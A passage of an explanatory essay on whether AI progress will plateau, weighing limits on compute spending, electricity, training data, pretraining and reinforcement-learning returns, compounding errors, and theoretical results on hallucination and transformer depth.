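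Readers of Nesov's article raised two objections. One estimated that growing chip production and better hardware would keep compute growing 1.56-fold a year, because chipmakers would have to accept lower profits once demand levelled off. Nesov replied that lower profits are a one-time saving, worth about three of the 22 years. Another reader expected AI progress to slow some time after compute does, because developers take time to make full use of their chips. If compute slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. A trainee could then get through most of the seven years before seeing AI progress slow.

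### Longer building times

Spending may also slow because larger projects take longer. Investors do not know how much a much bigger model will earn, so they prefer to pay for one expansion, see what its products earn, and then decide on the next. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait.

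In a made-up example, a developer's first tenfold expansion of compute takes two years, the second three and the third four. Its compute grows 3.2-fold a year during the first expansion, 2.2-fold during the second and 1.8-fold during the third. Growth slows even though investors are as enthusiastic as before, because they have to wait longer for answers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that longer waits would postpone the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

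The size of the delay is uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Investors also may not wait for results. Anthropic's lenders paid for buildings before the company had the revenue to fill them, and at the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments. The predicted slowdown has not appeared yet. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and the newer figure is threefold. The argument for a slowdown is more convincing for the early 2030s, when further growth would require many new chip factories and power plants.

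### Demand for what AI produces

Investors will keep paying as long as customers want more than the data centres can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares demand and supply in tokens. For supply, it estimates how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could process if they all ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6. It calculates how long the chips need for the arithmetic and for moving data to and from memory, then corrects the results using 111 real test runs.

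The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium-length ones, and only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of background material, which are common when agents work on large programs. Epoch AI estimates demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so demand may already exceed supply for long requests. Demand appears to grow about tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold. If demand was 1 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, it would catch up with capacity for medium-length requests in the second half of 2027.

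The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from the token counts that Google and other providers report, and nobody outside these companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are. If small models produce most of the new tokens, the need for chips grows much more slowly than the token count. The supply figure may also be too low for some kinds of work. Li finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, though that is still less than half of tenfold.

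If demand does exceed supply, the price of using the largest models should rise until some customers stop using them. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly enough to match today's best before long. Companies already steer people toward smaller models. According to an interview in Scientific American, ChatGPT by default chooses a model to suit each question, and Anthropic began giving users a smaller model unless they selected a larger one. Someone who uses only the default could therefore mistake a shortage of chips for a plateau in AI's abilities.

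Scarcity is good for investment because each chip earns more. Investors would have more to fear if demand growth slowed to, say, twofold a year while capacity still grew 3.4-fold. Prices would then drop, but the companies would still owe the hundreds of billions they had promised for chips and buildings.

### Electricity

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts each. It expects 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The forecast rests on a simple relation:

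growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in training time × growth in energy efficiency)

In the past, compute grew about fourfold each year, while training runs became 1.26 times as long and hardware 1.4 times as efficient, so power grew about 2.3-fold. Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because one that lasts more than 14 or 15 months is outperformed by one that starts later with better chips and methods. EPRI therefore expects power to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, though it considers the upper end harder to achieve. EPRI does not model whether the grid could supply that much.

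Developers' own plans are more modest. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and told investors it wants 30 by 2030, 龙 reports. If it reaches that target at the end of 2030, its power supply will have grown about 1.7-fold a year, compared with threefold in both 2024 and 2025. With hardware becoming 33% to 52% more efficient each year, its computing power would grow 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year, slower than the fourfold rate of recent years. A 4-gigawatt training run would use 13% of OpenAI's planned capacity, and a 16-gigawatt run would use more than half.

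Power shortages have already delayed projects. According to Futurum, Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders in early 2026 that it could not fill because it lacked power. In October it cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so some developers generate electricity on site. xAI, for example, ran gas generators at Colossus while it waited for a larger grid connection. Others rent sites that already have power, as Anthropic does from TeraWulf, a company that used to mine bitcoin. Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, and some have already linked data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

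Developers can afford to pay a lot to get power quickly. A gigawatt running all year costs about $0.6 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, a rough price for large users. Nvidia's chief executive says building a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Even if on-site generation tripled the price of electricity, it would add only $1.2 billion a year, much less than the cost of leaving the chips idle. Electricity is therefore more likely to delay projects than to make them unaffordable.

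### Local opposition

Money helps less where a community opposes a data centre. 龙 lists resistance from local governments, along with the difficulty of finding sites and getting permits, among the reasons Anthropic's computing deals may not all go ahead as planned. Opposition would matter most in the United States, because it has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

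But a developer that loses one site can usually look for another, in a different county or abroad, with some delay. Restrictions by states or Congress would be much harder to avoid. Even if they stopped all growth in compute for a year, the trainee's seven years would bring as much progress as 6.4 years at the old pace, if methods kept improving. Opposition would cause something like a plateau only if it held back construction for most of those seven years, in most of the countries where developers could build.

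## Checking the supply of training data

Even with enough chips, money and electricity, a developer still needs training data. Pretraining relies mostly on text written by people, and the supply grows slowly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

### How much data a larger model needs

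Until 2022, developers spent extra compute mainly on larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed that this was wasteful in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the combination with the lowest error at each level of compute. They found that as compute increased, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

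Their formula for a model's error shows why both have to grow:

error = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. E is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. A larger model reduces only the second term and more data reduces only the third, so increasing one without the other improves the model less and less.

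Two rules of thumb turn this into a data requirement. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. So

compute ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

The run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would therefore best suit a model with √(2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 120), or about 41 trillion, parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 820 trillion tokens. Because compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, ten times the compute requires only about 3.2 times the data (√10). If compute grows fourfold a year, the data needed doubles every year.

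The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is only approximate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) note in *Chinchilla Scaling* that other researchers have confirmed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, but that a lower ratio works best with better data. Developers often go far above 20 because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

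Sparse models may need even more data. A sparse model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have many more parameters for the same compute. But each sub-network is trained on only some of the tokens, which probably explains why the whole model needs more text. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements showing that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times as high as in an ordinary model when one parameter in eight is active, and six times as high when one in 32 is. A sixfold ratio multiplies the data needed for a given amount of compute by about 2.4 (√6), so the 2030 run would need 2,000 trillion tokens.

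### How much usable text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply. It estimates that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of text each, and that a token takes up about four bytes. These figures imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

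Much of this text is too poor to use. The researchers judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance, and that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having three to five times as much text. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition makes it four times as useful, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, which is close to their central estimate. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, a summary of the same research, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, and 姚 (2026), in the Chinese-language article *大模型竞争进入下半场*, both repeat the projection that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

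Current models are below the limit if the central estimate is right. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the rule of 20, that requires about 58 trillion tokens. A stock of 400 trillion tokens would be enough for 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 50 times as many. If compute grows fourfold a year, it would reach that level around 2029. The run that needs 820 trillion tokens would come a year later.

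Extra compute would still help if developers missed that target. A developer with 400 trillion tokens could spend 2 × 10²⁹ operations on a model with 83 trillion parameters instead of 41 trillion. The larger model would make up for part of the missing data, but the error would be higher than with the ideal mix of parameters and data. This gap in error widens as compute grows faster than the data supply.

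### Repeating the same text

The estimate of 400 trillion depends heavily on repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that models gain from seeing the same text several times, but less with each pass. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the result: about four passes are nearly as good as new text, and gains remain worthwhile up to about 16 passes and end at 40.

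Newer work suggests that large models benefit less from repeated data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, repeating some of the data up to dozens of times. They calculated how much new text would have lowered the error by the same amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that endless repetition is worth at most four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters. For a model with 41 trillion parameters, it implies a gain of only 4%. That model is almost 70,000 times larger than any they trained, so the 4% figure is an uncertain extrapolation. But if repetition does add almost nothing at that size, the effective stock is closer to 100 trillion tokens, and the shortage would begin around 2027 instead of 2029.

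Kim and colleagues are more optimistic, because they changed the training method as well. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data made the models worse, because they began memorising the text. A penalty on large parameter values about 30 times stronger than the standard one prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved the results further. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combination. They expect the advantage to last with larger datasets, but the 2030 run would need about four million times as many tokens as they used.

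There should be plenty of room for models to learn from less data. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares a small language model trained on about 230 billion words with a child, who encounters roughly 100 million by age 13. The comparison is loose, because children also learn by seeing, touching and talking with people. Still, it suggests that the need for trillions of words comes from today's methods and not from language itself.

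### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If an image or a second of video is equivalent to 22 text tokens, together they add about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the raw text of the indexed web. It is less clear how much a model can learn about a subject like law from video. Training on speech and text together has improved some models, but Epoch AI found little research on whether skills carry over from one kind of data to another.

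The largest stores of unused text are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. But training on private messages would be a grave violation of privacy. The text is also split among rival companies and is probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages.

Companies can also buy text. Amazon licensed articles from the New York Times in 2025, and 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies are ordering used books in lots of 1,000 to a million. These purchases improve the quality of training data more than they increase the amount. A million books of 100,000 words each come to about 125 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of what the 2030 run would need. Paying people to write would be far too slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their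 wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

These additions are easiest to compare by how long they postpone the shortage. Each doubling of the data postpones it by one year if compute grows fourfold a year, and by a year and a half if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of chip sales.

| Addition | Usable data multiplied by | Delay if compute grows 4-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
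|---|---|---|---|
| Images and video | about 2 | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| All private platforms and messages | about 3 | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| Kim and colleagues' training method | about 5 | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |

Together the three would postpone the shortage from 2029 to about 2034, just after the trainee finishes, even if compute kept growing fourfold. That is optimistic, because the private data is mostly out of reach and the training method is untested on large models. A switch to very sparse models would also make the shortage arrive more than a year earlier. The last column shows that if chips or money slow the growth of compute, the existing text lasts longer, so the limits on hardware and data do not simply add up.

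### Text written by models

AI systems can produce text in almost unlimited amounts. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024. Training on such text risks model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of what the previous one learned. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained models on the output of earlier models over several rounds. The output became more and more uniform and unrealistic.

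A model trained on another model's output can miss rare words and facts. Suppose one in every thousand words of human text is "heron", and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 words to train its successor. The chance that "heron" never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, the successor never learns the word, and neither does any later model that trains only on the successor's output. Real training sets are far larger, but some of the facts in them are so rare that they can be lost in the same way.

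The experiments that produced collapse replaced human text with generated text. Later experiments, including work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, trained models on both, so rare words and facts stayed in the training data. Stanford HAI reports that this can prevent collapse, but that adding more generated text does not necessarily make the model better. Developers can do the same, since the old human text remains available. New web pages are a worse source of human text than they used to be, because AI has written about half of newly published articles since early 2025.

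Even when training on generated text avoids collapse, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that such text can make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished models are no better than those trained on real data. Qin and colleagues tried rewriting existing documents, using a small model to paraphrase each one up to 16 times. For the smallest models, training on the paraphrases worked better than repeating the original documents, but the study's formula predicts almost no benefit above 7 billion parameters. A stronger paraphrasing model might do better.

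Careful selection of human text also helps. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, which was trained on carefully filtered data and has about 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results on a mathematics competition comparable, but its chart shows 78% for Olmo and 93% for Grok.

### Data from checked solutions

Generated data is most useful when a program can check it, as in reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Developers keep only the solutions that pass and train later models on them. These solutions can be better than the model's typical output because the check adds information the model lacked.

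Epoch AI has estimated how much compute it would take to produce pretraining data this carefully. Suppose a model writes the training data for a successor that will be trained with ten times as much compute. If the older model reasons step by step, using ten times the usual compute on each answer, its answers become about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. By the rule of 20, the older model has about a third as many parameters as the successor. Writing a token normally takes two operations per parameter, so with the extra reasoning each token takes 2 × 10 ÷ 3.2, or about six, operations per parameter of the successor. Training the successor on that token takes about the same number. Generating the data would therefore double the total compute, which sets a developer back only half a year if compute grows fourfold a year. When Epoch AI made the estimate in 2024,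 nobody had shown that the method works for pretraining the largest models.

The method depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the checker accepts 10% of the wrong answers, more than 90% of the accepted answers are wrong. A proof checker makes almost no such errors, but an AI system judging a business strategy or a treatment plan may make many. Using more compute to generate more attempts does not correct these errors.

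### Where data remains scarce

The shortage is most serious where checks are unreliable and written records are few. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is short of records because it trains models only on Polish from before 1918. Its 3.1 billion words are just enough for a model with 349 million parameters at the usual ratio of data to parameters, and extra chips cannot produce more Polish from that period. The project still trains larger models by repeating the text.

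A shortage of text is less serious for living languages, because text in one language can partly substitute for text in another. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A model can learn general knowledge from English text, but not local laws or customs recorded only in Chinese.

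Many professions have a similar gap. 姚 points out that the public web contains little specialised material on medicine, industrial maintenance or law. Much of what an experienced doctor or technician knows is in confidential files or was never written down. AI could therefore remain weaker in such work for some time after it has mastered mathematics and programming.

But companies are now paying to create the missing records. Snorkel AI, which sells training data made with the help of experts, increased its revenue 18-fold in a year. In a project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and tested the results against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The model identified a type of cancer with 93% accuracy. Another company, Mecka AI, pays people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines, and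 sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots. A shortage of records therefore protects a profession only while collecting them costs more than automating the work is worth.

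## Checking whether the training methods have a ceiling

Developers with plenty of chips and data would still face a plateau if their training methods stopped turning compute into ability. Measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning show how fast the returns are diminishing. Critics also argue on theoretical grounds that language models can never do certain things, no matter how much compute developers use.

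### Diminishing returns in pretraining

*Chinchilla Scaling* found that the program Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the constants in their error formula had stopped too early. With corrected constants, the formula is

error = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N⁰·³⁴⁸ + 2,085 ÷ D⁰·³⁶⁶

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and 1.82 is the floor that no model can get below. An error of 1.90 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely ones. The table applies the formula to models with 20 training tokens per parameter.

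| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Predicted error | Gap above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4's level) | 0.41 trillion | 1.901 | 0.084 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 trillion | 1.854 | 0.037 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ (feasible by 2030) | 41 trillion | 1.833 | 0.016 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute cuts the error by 0.047, and the next cuts it by only 0.021. Each removes about 56% of the remaining gap between the error and its floor. Halving that gap takes about 50 times the compute from any starting point, so steady gains need compute to keep multiplying. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that extra compute would hardly change the error once it is close enough to the floor.

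Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants put it at 1.69 and predict an error of 1.73 for the largest run in the table, which is impossible under the corrected formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for formulas that matched each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's result, and extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The formulas' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same error differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Better fitting would remove only some of this spread. On artificial data, two formulas within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, growing by a factor of 14 takes almost two years, and by a factor of 146 about three and a half.

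A small gap can also hide large differences in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a proof works, and one model has a 1% chance of choosing it correctly while a better model has a 90% chance. The better model's average error is only 0.00045 lower (ln 90 ÷ 10,000), although it can usually finish the proof.

For the same reason, we can't predict from falling error which abilities will appear. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, it jumped suddenly or got worse as models grew. Error and ability are still linked. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their error is equal, even if nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand.

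In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off, and sceptics concluded that AI progress was stalling. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pretraining was only one stage of development and that o1 had shown another way to improve models. OpenAI did quietly retire GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. But pretraining continued to produce gains. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's later model Mythos scored well above the trend, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

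### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The approach introduced with o1 also has diminishing returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the effect of using more compute for reinforcement learning during training with that of using more for inference, which gives a reasoning model longer to think each time someone uses it. He drew on OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. About 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord finds the same climb for several other models and benchmarks, though some level off below 80%. About 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much. OpenAI's curve for its next model, o3, is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26%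 to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more pretraining compute. That is three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many, matching the same gain would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

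Developers could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning used almost no compute. When it accounts for 1% of training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by less than a tenth. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. xAI's Grok 4 had apparently reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that developers would have to rely mainly on thinking time, which they pay for again with every use. In his view, they may have lost the ability to "effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

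Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain but says there is limited evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a common older one. If the slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000.

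The cost of thinking also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, in three to four years a thousand times as much thinking would cost no more than today's amount costs now. The decline may slow, and benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

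Readers of Ord's essay also objected, in the online discussion *How well does RL scale* (2025), that extra thinking time eventually stops helping any given model, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. Comparing the two as alternatives, they argued, therefore misses tasks that the older model could not do however long it thought. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer thinking useful, but doubted that customers would pay for it, since someone who spends about $1 a day on a chatbot would not pay $1,000 for a better one.

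Even if Ord's figures are right, they imply a slowdown rather than a plateau. Under those figures, a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute matches a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, so fourfold growth in reinforcement learning is worth about 1.6-fold growth in pretraining (the cube root of 4). If developers put all their extra compute into reinforcement learning and methods kept improving threefold a year, progress would continue at about 63% of its old pace. One reader guessed that the penalty is milder, which would give 72% to 81%.

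The events of 2026 support both sides. Reinforcement learning now takes most of the training compute, 80,000 Hours reports, so it can no longer grow faster than the total. Long thinking has also become as important as Ord expected. The systems that solved a famous open problem in mathematics appear to have thought for the equivalent of about a thousand years. But AI ability did not stall when that faster growth in reinforcement learning ended. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours writer forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September 2026 it had solved nearly everything the benchmark could measure.

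### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Reinforcement learning might also have a ceiling if it only makes a model more likely to do things it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. "Pass@256" is the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.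 In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The researchers also read some of the reasoning to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. Of the 25 hardest problems that an original model solved on a school mathematics test, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but the version without that training could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

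These results matter less in practice than they might seem. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts will almost certainly solve a problem within 256 tries, but someone still has to recognise the correct answer. When there is no reliable way to do that, raising the success rate from 2% to 60% makes a useless model useful.

Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce abilities a model lacked before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen programs in it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none within 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it works by strengthening successful attempts, and there were none. The researchers therefore first rewarded programs that passed some of the tests, then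 rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 further training steps, then rose abruptly, and the finished model solved the whole family. In another test, trained models could combine skills they had practised separately, but they still struggled with problems that needed a completely different approach.

The two sets of results probably differ because the training problems differed in difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic stories with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had been trained on. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on problems of that length. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on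 longer problems by up to 42%. For problems in an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if pretraining had included almost no examples of that setting, but worked if 1% of the pretraining data came from it.

Developers could therefore keep extending a model's abilities by giving it harder problems as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 on three model families when a teacher helped with problems near the limit of the models' ability. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a model on pairs of linked problems and raised its accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

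All of these experiments used small models and answers that a program could check. The results are harder to predict when success is difficult to judge, as with a business strategy. Some skills do transfer from checkable tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, o1 got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it specifically for law. AI can also grade AI, because judging a strategy is easier than inventing one, but the grader's errors then enter the training. The difficulty of judging success is a more plausible cause of a partial plateau than any limit on reinforcement learning itself.

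### Errors that build up over long tasks

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because every step can introduce an error. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a model completes 100 steps without one only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If it corrects 90% of them, the rate of lasting errors drops to 0.1% per step, and it completes the 100 steps without a lasting error about 90% of the time. Checking works less well when the misunderstanding that caused an error also affects the check.

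Ord has proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate per unit of time. *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility* (2026) gives the example of an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time, a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task 6% of the time. The METR results for September 2026 show a slower decline. The best models completed three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 16-hour tasks about 30% of the time, but they completed them about 50% of the time. Agents may be repairing some of their errors, or some of the long tasks may be easier than their length suggests.

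In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had models solve a puzzle that takes over a million moves. They asked several fresh copies of a model for each move and chose the move by vote, and the system finished without a mistake. Unlike most office work, the puzzle divides into small steps with clear right answers. Compounding errors therefore make long, messy projects hard, but they don't set a maximum length for the tasks AI can complete.

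### What mathematical proofs rule out

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that the networks used in language models are, in a single pass, no more powerful than circuits of fixed depth. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot work out where each of five cups ends up after an arbitrarily long series of shuffles.

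A model can loosen this limit by writing out its steps. It can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle and read it back before working out the next, so a longer text allows more steps in sequence. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with enough written steps, such a network can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof helps explain why so much of the recent progress has come from longer reasoning, but it doesn't show that training will find the right parameters, and the written steps take compute. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single pass.

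Other proofs concern hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli imagine a numbered list of all possible models. They define a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The argument applies to any computer program, but it does not show that the errors will be frequent or concern questions anyone asks.

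Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) is closer to everyday use. It deals with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model whose probabilities match the data will be wrong about roughly 20% or more of the birthdays it produces. But a developer can train the finished model to say that it does not know, or let it look the answer up. A later paper by Kalai and colleagues argues that hallucination persists because tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Hallucination remains a practical problem, especially in medicine. In mathematics, developers can avoid much of it by having a program check each proof, as they did for many of the results of 2026.

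### The Apple puzzle experiments

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. The team tested models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had more available. Giving the models the solution method hardly helped.

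Critics soon found faults in the tests. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so every model was certain to fail them. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could write. Solving one with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which would need about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, but the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models did well.

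These objections do not explain every failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models still stumbled on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which needs only 255 moves. On river crossings that had a solution, the models handled more than 100 pairs of travellers. The Apple experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long mechanical procedures in text, but not that reasoning has a ceiling. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move puzzle was also a Tower of Hanoi, with 20 discs.

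### The physical world and learning on the job

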